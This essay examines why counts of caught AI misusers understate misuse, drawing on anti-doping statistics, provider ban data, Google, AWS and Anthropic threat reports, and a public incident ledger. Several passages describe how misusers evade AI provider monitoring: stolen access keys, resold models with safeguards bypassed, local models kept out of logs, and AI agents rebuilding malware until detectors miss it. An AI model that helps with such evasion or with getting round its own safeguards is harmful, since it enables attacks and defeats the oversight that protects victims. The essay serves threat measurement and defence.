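# Measuring AI misuse when only clumsy misusers get caught

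## Why counts of caught misusers mislead, and what anti-doping offers

Most figures on the misuse of artificial intelligence count only cases that somebody noticed, such as accounts that a company banned or attacks that a security firm traced. They leave out people who went unnoticed, and nobody can tell from the count alone how many there are. Sport has had the same problem for longer. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, officials tested 440 athletes for doping and found 2 positive, or 0.5%. At the same event Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, used a survey that masked each athlete's answer, and estimated that at least 30% had knowingly doped in the past year. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, later re-examined that estimate against further evidence.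 Even if the true share were 3%, a tenth of the survey's 30%, the tests would have caught only about one doper in seven.

Part of the gap comes from the two methods measuring different things. A positive test shows that a particular substance was in the body within a short window, as the review *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* points out, while the survey covered any banned substance or method over twelve months. The comparison is useful because it shows that test results, which people read as a measure of doping, measure something much narrower.

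Multiplying the number of positives by a fixed factor would work only if the tests missed a constant share of dopers. The same survey team also worked at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha later in 2011, where 24 of 670 tested athletes were positive and the survey's lower estimate was 45%. If the survey rates at both events held among the athletes who gave samples, testing caught roughly one doper in 66 at Daegu and one in 13 at Doha. The exact factors are unreliable because Daegu had only two positives, but a multiplier taken from one event would have been badly wrong at the other, even though they were only a few months apart.

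A steady rate of positive tests also reveals little about how common doping is. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for testing worldwide, recorded 288,865 samples in 2023, of which 0.80% were positive, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The rate was 0.77% in 2022 and, according to the French anti-doping agency AFLD's *Activity Report 2025* (2026), 0.78% in 2024. Rates like these could mean either that few athletes dope and the tests work well, or that many dope and the tests miss most of them. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* raises this doubt and cites published estimates of doping in competitive sport that range from 0% to 73%.

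A count of banned accounts or reported attacks would also miss some AI misuse. Suppose a company bans twice as many accounts this year as last. Misuse may have doubled, the company may have built a better filter, or more careless newcomers may have arrived while careful misusers carried on as before. Someone then selects which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It states that its cases are the most notable and novel the company found, not typical misuse.

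### The basic terms

Misuse here means a person or group using an AI system to do harm, such as intrusion, fraud, covert influence or weapons work. Someone who has a chatbot write fake invoices is misusing it, but a security tester who has it attack an employer's servers with permission is not, even if the two type similar requests. A provider is a company that runs an AI model and can see how its customers use it, as Anthropic can with Claude. A person who downloads a model and runs it at home has no provider.

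Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would have achieved without it. A fraudster who could contact 50 people a day by hand, and contacts 500 with a model, has a tenfold uplift in reach, though perhaps a much smaller one in money stolen. Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. An expert who would have broken into a network anyway may do great harm with AI but get little uplift from it.

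The detected record consists of the misuse cases that a provider, security firm, government or victim noticed and reported. If a bank discovers that thieves used an AI-generated voice to authorise a transfer and tells the police, the case enters the record. If the bank writes the loss off as ordinary fraud, the case is left out even though the bank noticed the theft. An AI misuser can therefore stay out of the record when the crime is discovered but the use of AI is not, a situation with no close equivalent in sport.

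Prevalence is the share of a defined population that does something in a defined period. If 30 of a service's 1,000 customers attempted fraud in March, the prevalence of attempted fraud among them that month was 3%. The figure depends on the population and period chosen, which is one reason doping estimates differ so widely.

Detection probability is the chance that a given actor or operation enters the detected record. Suppose ten groups run the same scam and two are caught. The average detection probability looks like 20%, but two of the groups may have been almost certain to be caught and the other eight almost certain not to be. In that case, the average would not be a useful estimate of the detection probability for any of those eight.

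Sensitivity and specificity describe a test rather than an actor. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, so a filter that flags 60 of 100 fraudulent accounts has a sensitivity of 60%. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that the test passes, so if the same filter passes 990 of 1,000 honest accounts, its specificity is 99%. Even with a very sensitive test, detection probability is low if most guilty actors are never tested.

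### Why a test built to avoid false accusations undercounts

Most tests return a measurement rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to decide how extreme the measurement must be to count as a positive. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more true cases.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 athletes dope. With a strict threshold, the test might have a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 99.9%. It would flag 15 dopers and, on average, just under one innocent athlete, for an official rate of about 1.6%. With a looser threshold, sensitivity might rise to 50% while specificity drops to 95%. The test would then flag 150 dopers and 35 innocent athletes, for a rate of 18.5%. That is much closer to the true rate of 30%, but the looser threshold would be intolerable as a basis for suspensions because almost one in five of the flagged athletes is innocent.

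Because an anti-doping authority can end careers, it rightly sets a strict threshold for a positive test, accepting that it will miss some dopers in order to avoid accusing clean athletes. In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) give this priority of specificity over sensitivity as one reason official figures understate doping. They add that low doses are detectable only for a very short time. The undercount therefore comes from using enforcement tests to measure prevalence, and better laboratory work would reduce it but not eliminate it.

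The pressure to require stronger evidence before flagging anyone grows when the guilty are rare. *The Olympics and harm reduction?* notes that false positives become more likely as the number of tests rises and as actual doping becomes less common. This problem is harder for a large AI provider than for any sports body. Suppose a service has a million customers, 200 of them misusers. A filter with 99% specificity would flag about 10,000 innocent customers. Cutting that to 100 would require 99.99% specificity, which usually means missing more of the 200 misusers.

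A strict threshold disproportionately misses people who kept the dose small or the request bland, so the record of caught cases is skewed as well as short. *The Olympics and harm reduction?* summarises a review by Pluim of the 40 doping cases in tennis from 2003 to 2007. In only 13 had the player taken a prohibited substance to enhance performance, and recreational drugs such as cannabis and cocaine made up 40% of the cases. A profile of the doping tennis player based on those cases would largely describe people who were not trying to gain an advantage and had less reason to plan around a test.

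### What "sophisticated" runs together

Reports of computer intrusions often use the word "sophisticated", which covers at least three separate things: technical skill (the ability to build tools and make them work), resources (money, staff and time) and concealment skill (the ability to stay unnoticed). From here on, "skilled" misusers are those with high concealment skill and "clumsy" misusers are those with little, regardless of their technical skill or resources. For example, a brilliant programmer who leaves their plans on an open server is a clumsy misuser.

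Security analysts have separated these qualities before. In *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, Casey (2007) described attackers for Intel by eight attributes, with separate entries for resources, skill level and visibility. Under visibility, a covert attacker means to hide only their identity, while a clandestine attacker means to hide the attack as well. These categories describe what attackers intend, but a count of caught misusers depends on their ability to stay hidden, and many people who intend to stay hidden fail.

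The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* comes closer to that ability. It uses a framework by David Aitel, a former operator at the US National Security Agency, with six components. One is operational security (protecting an operation's secrecy, even after partial discovery), and others include the sourcing and testing of tools. An actor can be strong on one component and weak on another. Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed centrifuges, appears to have had extensive test facilities but comparatively less operational security. The operators of Project Sauron, an espionage toolkit, used different infrastructure and techniques for each target and went at least five years without public detection. By contrast, the British telecoms company TalkTalk called one of its 2015 breaches "sophisticated and coordinated", but the hackers had used a well-worn technique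 and left enough evidence to be caught fairly quickly. Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

Even Sauron is an example only because somebody eventually found it. A paper about sophistication can't include operations that nobody found, so the upper end of its scale is a guess based on those that almost escaped detection.

Of these three qualities, only concealment skill directly affects who gets caught. Attackers with more money can hide better by paying for separate tools for each target instead of reusing one set. Greater technical reach can make attackers easier to catch, because breaking into hundreds of systems gives hundreds of owners a chance to notice.

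AI can help misusers attack more targets without making them better at hiding. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the clearest case. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group compromised more than 600 FortiGate devices, which are network firewalls, in over 55 countries. AWS rated the actor's own technical ability as low to medium. The actor used commercial AI services to write attack plans and so many custom tools that they would normally have suggested a well-resourced development team. The actor mostly failed against properly defended targets and moved on. AWS could describe the campaign in such detail because the actor stored plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. If a more careful person had used the same AI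 services, AWS might have found only scattered break-ins and no evidence of AI.

This argument has limits, because AI can also help misusers hide. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. But the group was doing this through Claude, and Anthropic saw it. An actor who is nearly invisible to the victim may still be visible to the AI provider. Other actors in the same report tried to hide from the provider too, using stolen access keys so that their activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Anthropic found them as well, but no one can tell from the detected cases how many others did the same without being caught.

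### Three methods from sport, and where the analogy is weak

One of the three methods that anti-doping researchers use to study doping that tests miss relies on markers. A marker is a measurable quantity that the hidden behaviour shifts, though no single value proves the behaviour occurred. The Athlete Biological Passport tracks several markers in each athlete's blood over time. Researchers can also compare a whole field of athletes with a reference curve, which is the distribution the marker would have if nobody, or everybody, doped. Faiss and colleagues used this comparison to estimate that 18% of endurance athletes at Daegu were blood doping. The method depends on knowing the marker's normal range.

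Another is randomized response, the kind of survey used at Daegu. Chance masks each answer, so researchers can estimate the group's rate but can't tell what any one person did. They need a population that they can find and survey, and that mostly follows the instructions. Noncompliance, whether from lying, carelessness or confusion, can distort the result.

The remaining method is retesting, which means analysing stored samples again with a technique that did not exist when officials collected them. It can catch people whose doping was undetectable at the time, but only if somebody decided years earlier to keep the sample. Programmes store only a limited number of samples. Ireland's, for example, placed 108 in long-term storage in 2024, according to Sport Ireland's *Anti-Doping Annual Report 2024*.

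All three depend on features of elite sport that AI misuse lacks. Athletes are registered, so researchers can calculate a percentage of a known total. Daegu had 1,841 athletes on its list, and the survey team approached 1,290 of them in person and got answers from 1,203. Nobody has a list of the world's AI misusers, or even of its AI users. The number of accounts doesn't show how many users there are, because one person can open several, a group can share one, and a thief can use someone else's.

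Athletes are also few, and the authorities know where to find them. Before the Tokyo Olympics, the body that polices doping in athletics concentrated on a pool of 782 athletes and drew up a testing plan for each, according to Sports247's *AIU details comprehensive testing programme ahead of Tokyo Olympics*. Athletes in the main testing pools must report their whereabouts so that testers can arrive without notice, the ITA (International Testing Agency) explains. In swimming and the other aquatic sports, the Aquatics Integrity Unit's *2025 Anti-Doping Testing Statistics* (2026) reports 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes, about three each. Repeated samples from a known person make a personal baseline possible. An AI provider may hold far more data on an account than any laboratory holds on an athlete, but that data covers only the provider's own service, and a misuser who suspects they have been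 noticed can start again elsewhere under another name.

A banned substance in a sample is a chemical fact whatever the athlete intended, but AI misuse has no equivalent marker. AWS warns that legitimate security testers use the tools in the FortiGate campaign every day, so finding them on a system does not by itself show a compromise. A marker for AI misuse would have to distinguish between people who do nearly the same thing for opposite reasons.

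## How AI misuse comes to light, and what the record shows

AI misuse usually comes to light in one of five ways. The provider notices it in its own logs, an analyst recognises machine-written code, investigators reconstruct an attack on a victim's systems, the attacker leaves something exposed, or another organisation passes on a warning. These routes catch different kinds of actor, so the mix of detected cases depends heavily on who was looking and where.

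### Provider logs

A provider's logs record what customers ask for and what the model does in response, so they are the most direct evidence of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

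Most of these actors used Claude to prepare attacks. It helped 560 of them (67%) write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

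The 6.5% figure can't be generalized to all attackers who use AI. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, and Guru and colleagues chose them because the company knew enough about their activity to map it onto the catalogue. An account with only a few ambiguous requests would be hard to map, and Anthropic might never have banned it.

The trend over the year is also hard to interpret. The share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards more dangerous work, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic has since expanded its detection of the techniques associated with high scores, so next year's set should contain more high-risk actors even if misusers behave as before.

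Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider range of misuse, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). Because the company picked the most notable and novel cases, the report is good evidence of what misusers can do with Claude, but not of how often they do it.

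Only one misuse case in Anthropic's report, a distillation case, involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic notes that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may well have gone elsewhere because of the safeguards. But the report would look the same if a few attackers had got past the safeguards undetected.

Logs also identify an account rather than a person. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, took one target's AI access keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models and automated systems that keep registering new accounts. A banned account may therefore belong to a reseller with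 hundreds of customers.

Some services that look independent of the big providers are still visible to them. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service sold as an independent model, actually relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. The companies running those models could in principle see the requests, but might not be able to tell one Xanthorox customer from another.

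Misuse is harder to recognise when an actor divides the work between several models, because no single company sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. OpenAI adds that misusers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. A provider may therefore see someone translating a few paragraphs and have no way of knowing that the text is for a network of fake accounts.

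Provider logs don't record the use of open-weight models that people download and run themselves, so evidence that attackers do this has to come from other sources. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* summarises Google research on UNC6508, a China-linked group that attacked US medical facilities and ran a local model inside cloud systems it had compromised. Investigators could look for evidence in those systems, an option they would not have had if the group had used its own hardware.

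### Machine-written traces in recovered code

Without logs, analysts can look for signs of AI in the attacker's code, and sometimes the evidence is direct. PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in Google's May report, contains a written prompt and sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models, which replies with instructions on where to tap.

More often, analysts have to infer AI use from the style of the code. Jia, writing for the security firm ReliaQuest, describes malicious tools from real incidents that contained repetitive explanatory comments, generic variable names and padding. In CANFAIL, malware that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, Google's analysts found comments explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing. They concluded that the attackers had probably asked a model for filler to disguise the malicious code.

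This route mostly catches people who use a model's output with little or no editing. It can also produce false positives. Many human programmers write code that reads like a tutorial, and legitimate developers now publish a lot of AI-written code, which an attacker might copy without using a model.

Google's best-known case of this kind, also from the May report, involved a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Criminal groups were planning a mass attack using a script that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular web-based administration tool, though they would still have needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the maker and believes it may have stopped the criminals from using the script. This was the first time Google had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

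Google based its "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to write the script on the script's structure and content. It did not claim to have seen anyone do so, and its own logs were not the source, since it didn't think they had used Gemini. The code was neatly formatted, like a textbook example, and full of tutorial-style comments. It also included a severity score, on the standard scale for software flaws, that a model appeared to have made up. Google thought the flaw itself was also consistent with AI use. The software's developer had written in an exception based on misplaced trust, and Google argues that language models are good at spotting this sort of faulty logic, whereas traditional scanning tools mainly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data.

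Without the comments and the invented score, Google would have had only two clues, the neat formatting and the type of flaw. Human programmers often write neat code, and human researchers were finding logic flaws long before language models existed. Those two clues might have justified suspicion, but probably not high confidence.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts out thinking that AI and human authorship are equally likely. If the comments and the made-up score are 50 times as likely in an AI-written script as in a human one, the probability of AI authorship rises to 98%. If the only evidence is neat formatting and the type of flaw, and these are together only twice as likely in an AI-written script, it rises to 67%. Without the comments and the score, an identical attack with the same help from AI could have been recorded as an ordinary zero-day.

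Google concluded that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working attack. The comments and the score are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. The evidence that AI helped to *find* the flaw is much weaker, and is mainly the type of flaw. This matters for uplift because writing the code for a known flaw may save a competent attacker a few hours, while finding a new flaw makes possible an attack that might not otherwise have happened.

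The case shows when Google first recognised an AI-made zero-day, not when the first one appeared. Analysts who re-examine old malware may find earlier examples.

### What victims find

Investigators who examine a victim's systems after a break-in may find the attacker's tools and a record of the attacker's commands. This evidence can expose people who use private models, because finding it doesn't depend on an AI provider. But the victim has to notice the break-in, look closely enough to recognise that AI was used, and tell somebody.

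Switzerland's first cases came to light in late November 2026, when the victims came forward voluntarily, all within a few days. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Four of the five attacks succeeded, including two of the three on operators of critical infrastructure. Nobody knows who the attackers were.

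Four successes out of five isn't a reliable success rate, because a company has far more reason to investigate and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The agency's first notice, two days earlier, mentioned only cases in which the attackers had succeeded. The companies that came forward may also differ from those that kept quiet, and neither group includes companies that haven't noticed anything.

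In the same week, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said more broadly that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for authorised security testing in which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC named Artex as the framework getting the most attention. In September, Martin (2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*) had written that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

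The increase is probably at least partly real, since these frameworks are free and, according to the NCSC, attackers can combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But people had also started looking for them. The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November, and the Swiss reports arrived within the next two weeks. A company that knows what an Artex attack looks like can now recognize activity it might have dismissed in August as routine scanning. The Swiss agency also found that the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October, although this counts tools, not attacks.

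Victims can recognise these attacks largely because the current frameworks are noisy. The NCSC considers them easy to detect but warns that later ones may put more emphasis on stealth. But Italy's national incident response team, whose bulletin The Hacker News also covers, found that each individual action already looked like normal traffic. The agents were recognisable from context, such as where requests came from, how often they arrived and in what order.

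An attacker who uses AI only to choose targets or draft a convincing email may leave the victim with no evidence of AI use. Jia warns that typos, awkward wording and clumsy formatting, which people once relied on to spot malicious messages, are becoming less dependable signs because AI easily removes them.

### Slips and warnings

The most detailed accounts of AI misuse tend to come from attackers' own mistakes. In November 2026 Google reported that attackers had, for the first time, automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human involved. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the evidence came from a server the operator had left exposed. It held a system named exploit_agent, which compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch was announced to work out what the patch had fixed. The system then wrote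 an attack and launched it against sites that might not have updated. The server also held data stolen from victims and a configuration file with comments in Russian, including one on what the AI access keys were for.

The system was connected to several commercial and local models. If the operator had secured the server, each provider might have seen some of the requests, and no provider would have seen those that went to the local models. Victims would have seen attacks on recently patched flaws, which human attackers also make routinely. Google might have suspected AI but would have had much less reason to conclude that the attacks ran without a person directing them.

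The FortiGate campaign that AWS uncovered is similar, and so is one of the ShinyHunters cases. A French-speaking operator built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The engineering was ambitious, but the operator had little skill at concealment. Anthropic found that they had exposed the address of one of their own servers, several access tokens for Telegram bots and the login details for a proxy.

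Cases like these shape people's idea of what an AI-using attacker is like, because careful attackers give investigators much less to write about.

Warnings from other organisations also add to the record. Anthropic shares what it learns with authorities and other companies, and the FBI alert told potential victims which sectors Artex users had been attacking since at least August. Such warnings help find people who reuse tools, addresses or malware that somebody has already seen, but do little to expose people whose tools are new.

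Warnings also show that different observers sometimes see the same activity. In July 2026 Microsoft reported on a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later described a Russian espionage group that used Claude to help carry out that method. Microsoft could see what happened to the victims, while Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do.

### The public ledger

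Security writer Daniel Miessler has tried to collect the published hacking cases in one place because he wanted to know how much attackers are really using AI (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026). His ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), contained 289 cases from 240 sources by 17 November 2026. Each entry is one operation that a provider, security firm, government or news outlet has written about and in which AI use is either stated or credibly suspected. The ledger includes deepfake fraud as well as computer intrusion.

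| Year | Reported cases | Cases in which AI carried out attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

In the remaining cases, AI assisted a human. The growth in attacks that AI carried out wholly or partly by itself must be real to some extent, since the models of 2024 were much worse at this kind of work. The exact share is less trustworthy because attacks by autonomous agents are newsworthy and, with today's frameworks, conspicuous, while few people would now write a report about a criminal who used a chatbot to polish an email. Miessler warns on the site that these are counts of published reports, not of actual incidents.

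Miessler grades 146 of the cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. A case is confirmed if the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI, with evidence such as provider logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model. A case is strong if a credible firm or agency infers AI use from something like the style of the code. A case is suspected if the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

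The grades therefore depend on how clearly somebody could see that AI was used, not on how serious the attack was. A minor scam in a provider's logs could be graded "confirmed", while Google's zero-day from May fits the description of a "strong" case. An attack that used a private model and left no obvious traces might be graded "suspected", if it appeared at all.

Outsiders would struggle to check much of the ledger. The published reports name a model in only 119 of the 289 cases, so for the other 170 it is unclear which provider's logs, if any, would contain the evidence. Only 57 cases have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. A case with one publisher may still be accurate, but a provider is often the only organisation with the logs, so nobody else could notice if it misread them. Miessler says he has "definitely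 missed some and gotten some wrong", and invites corrections.

The ledger is also small compared with what providers detect. Its 289 operations cover almost four years and every company, while the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed were only some of those that one company banned in one year. The two numbers count different things, because one operation can use many accounts and many banned accounts never reach a victim. Even so, most of the misuse that providers detect probably never appears in a public list.

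Miessler also keeps an index of 154 open-source frameworks for AI-driven hacking. Published reports tie 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups. The other 140 may have no criminal users, or may have some whom nobody has noticed.

### Do only clumsy misusers get caught?

The exposed servers are evidence that carelessness gets people caught. But the record also includes actors who were careful in important ways, so it is too strong to say that *only* clumsy misusers get caught.

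The best counterexample to the claim that only clumsy misusers get caught is the Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products began to detect it. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and military drone makers, and took steps to keep the owners of hijacked WhatsApp accounts from noticing that it was copying their messages.

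Another is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the suspected state-sponsored group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. It received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk actors. It stood out for how it had connected Claude to other tools so that the model could run most of an attack. Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". Providers can evidently catch some people whose amount of activity doesn't stand out.

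Both groups used Claude, so their concealment was weakest where Anthropic was looking. Treating concealment skill as a single quantity is therefore misleading. If the Russian group had used a private model, Microsoft's investigation might still have brought it into the record, but perhaps as an ordinary espionage case with no mention of AI.

A weaker version of the premise still holds. Misusers who hide better are less likely to enter the record, and some of the routes into it depend almost entirely on mistakes. Estimating misuse requires knowing how much less likely they are, which can't be determined from the record.

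The same problem affects a result from the 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an actor's technical skill and the other parts of the risk score. They take this as a sign that skill is a poor guide to how much an actor gains from AI. That may be true of the people Anthropic caught, but the relationship could be quite different among all misusers if the most skilled are missing from the set.

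The record may also contain few skilled misusers because few exist. A well-staffed intelligence service that already has good tools might gain little from a commercial model and decide that the gain isn't worth leaving its plans in a foreign company's logs. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, takes the opposite view. ITPro quotes him as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations have benefited. He presents this as an assumption rather than a count. If it is right, nearly all serious attackers already use AI, and the important unknown is how much it helps them.

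### Old methods or a new threat

People who study the same record disagree about what it means. In October 2025 OpenAI said the misusers it had caught were adding AI to old methods, and a 2026 article in the journal *International Security* expresses doubt that AI is revolutionising cyber conflict. The NCSC similarly said that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it had seen were new, and that the AI agents' tools offered no capability that a typical attacker would lack. It thought that basic security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks.

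Many cases support this view, with attackers getting in through stolen passwords, exposed keys or software that the victim had failed to update. The NCSC is also well placed to judge. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that the agency's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources, so it may know of cases that outsiders do not.

But AI can give an attacker a large uplift even when the attack contains nothing new. The NCSC itself says the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. Anthropic describes a ShinyHunters affiliate that broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Criminals could have done this by hand, but they would have needed more people or more time.

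Defenders are also best at recognising the familiar methods, because warnings describe attacks that somebody has already seen and victims check for weaknesses they have heard about. The record would therefore consist mostly of old methods even if a few skilled actors were using AI to find new ones. Google's zero-day shows that at least one group had a new flaw ready to use. The NCSC's finding is strong evidence about common attacks but much weaker evidence about rare, careful ones.

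In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term. Anthropic's experience suggests this was at least partly wrong. By September 2026, the company had seen the operating model of the November 2025 espionage campaign spread to every class of actor it investigated, including lone individuals. The most advanced uses may still be limited to states, which are also best able to keep their activity out of the record.

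The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2025 that outsiders would no longer be able to see AI misuse as attackers began running models on their own machines. That has started to happen, as UNC6508 and the exploit_agent server show, but many attackers still use commercial models, including some who think they are buying an independent one. If more of them switch to running their own models, providers will ban fewer accounts, and the published figures could fall while misuse rises.

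## Defining the quantity and modelling what detection misses

Estimating misuse from a count of banned accounts requires deciding what to estimate and modelling how detection works. The choice of unit, population and period alone can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

### Choosing what to count

Moore and Clayton (2010), in *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, imagine a phishing gang that lures people to fake websites to steal their passwords. The gang buys 1,000 domains for its pages from a dozen registrars with 50 stolen credit cards, and moves money out of 100 customer accounts, causing a loss in six cases. Depending on the unit counted, it has committed 1,000, 12, 50, 100 or 6 crimes. Moore and Clayton found that organisations tended to choose the unit that suited them. British banks published only the money they failed to recover, which kept the total low, while security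 companies published ever-growing counts of domains and web addresses, which made their products look important.

Counts from real data can vary just as much, depending on what is counted. In July 2012, criminals impersonating PayPal used about 26,900 web addresses on 13,018 hostnames, which led to 2,383 IP addresses. Moore and Clayton, in *Discovering Phishing Dropboxes Using Email Metadata*, estimated that at most 120 to 160 criminals were responsible.

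AI misuse can be counted in at least five units: accounts, actors, operations, victims and the harm that AI added. These counts can differ widely, as a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 shows. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, using only AI access keys stolen from other customers. The campaign counts as one actor and one operation, but it adds nothing to a count of accounts that misusers opened themselves. One of the activist's techniques worked against at least four websites. From another victim, a platform for managing political campaigns, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The number of victims could be a handful of organisations or well over 100,000 people.

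Public lists of incidents have to decide what counts as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed incidents involving AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it had. Definitions also differ between lists. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two well-known general databases of AI incidents, one with 1,460 incidents and the other with 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 "hazards". Some of the entries are news stories about a pattern, or about a weakness that somebody might exploit, rather than single incidents.

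The choice of population matters most when the result is a percentage. If 100 skilled misusers use a service with a million customers, they are 0.01% of its customers, but they could be 10% of its misusers and a majority of the skilled intruders in some country. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2021 results of a Dutch government survey of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Self-employed people suffered 4,000 of the 6,300 attacks, but only 0.3% of self-employed people were attacked, compared with 4% of companies with at least 250 employees. One person could therefore correctly say that most victims work for themselves while another correctly says that large companies are at far greater risk.

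The period affects both the number of actors and the chance of catching them. A service misused by the same 100 people every month has 100 misusers over the year, but if 100 new people replace them each month, it has 1,200. An actor with a 2% chance of detection each month has about a 22% chance over twelve months, if the months are independent. A detection probability is therefore close to meaningless without a period, and dividing a year's cases by a monthly probability would greatly overestimate the number of such actors.

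The best unit to count depends on the decision. A provider hiring reviewers needs the number of accounts, and an insurer needs the number of victims. The examples below count actors over one year because the question is how many skilled misusers the record misses.

### Why the number of users is not the uplift

Even a perfect count of misusers would not show how much AI helps them. Anthropic divides this uplift into speed, scale and depth, and its cases suggest what each could mean in practice. On speed, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. On scale, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Depth is harder to quantify, but the Russian espionage group that rebuilt its own malware also spent several days taking apart a drone's vision software, and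 learned its design, components and suppliers.

These figures describe what people did with AI. Measuring the uplift also requires an estimate of what the same people would have done without it, which no log contains. The Russian-speaking criminal had already been breaking into hotel-booking and financial platforms, so an analyst might compare the pace of those earlier attacks with the later ones. Most cases in the record have no earlier activity to use as a baseline.

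Counting users can be a badly misleading way to measure how much AI adds to misuse. Suppose 900 clumsy fraudsters each steal $1,000 a year without AI and $1,200 with it, while 100 skilled ones each steal $50,000 without it and $60,000 with it. AI adds $180,000 to what the clumsy group steals and $1 million to what the skilled group steals, so the skilled are 10% of the users but account for 85% of the added losses. If the skilled fraudsters already had tools as good as anything a model could write, they would still be 10% of the users but would account for none of the added losses. Estimating the total uplift therefore requires separate estimates of the number of actors in each group and the average gain per actor, which are multiplied for each group and then added together.

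### From detected cases to hidden ones

The selection model connects the record to the population behind it. If N actors exist and each has a probability p of entering the record, the record should contain about n = N × p of them. Turned round, this gives

N = n / p

or the number detected divided by the detection probability. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) makes the same point in words: the lower the probability of capture, the more the observed number has to be inflated.

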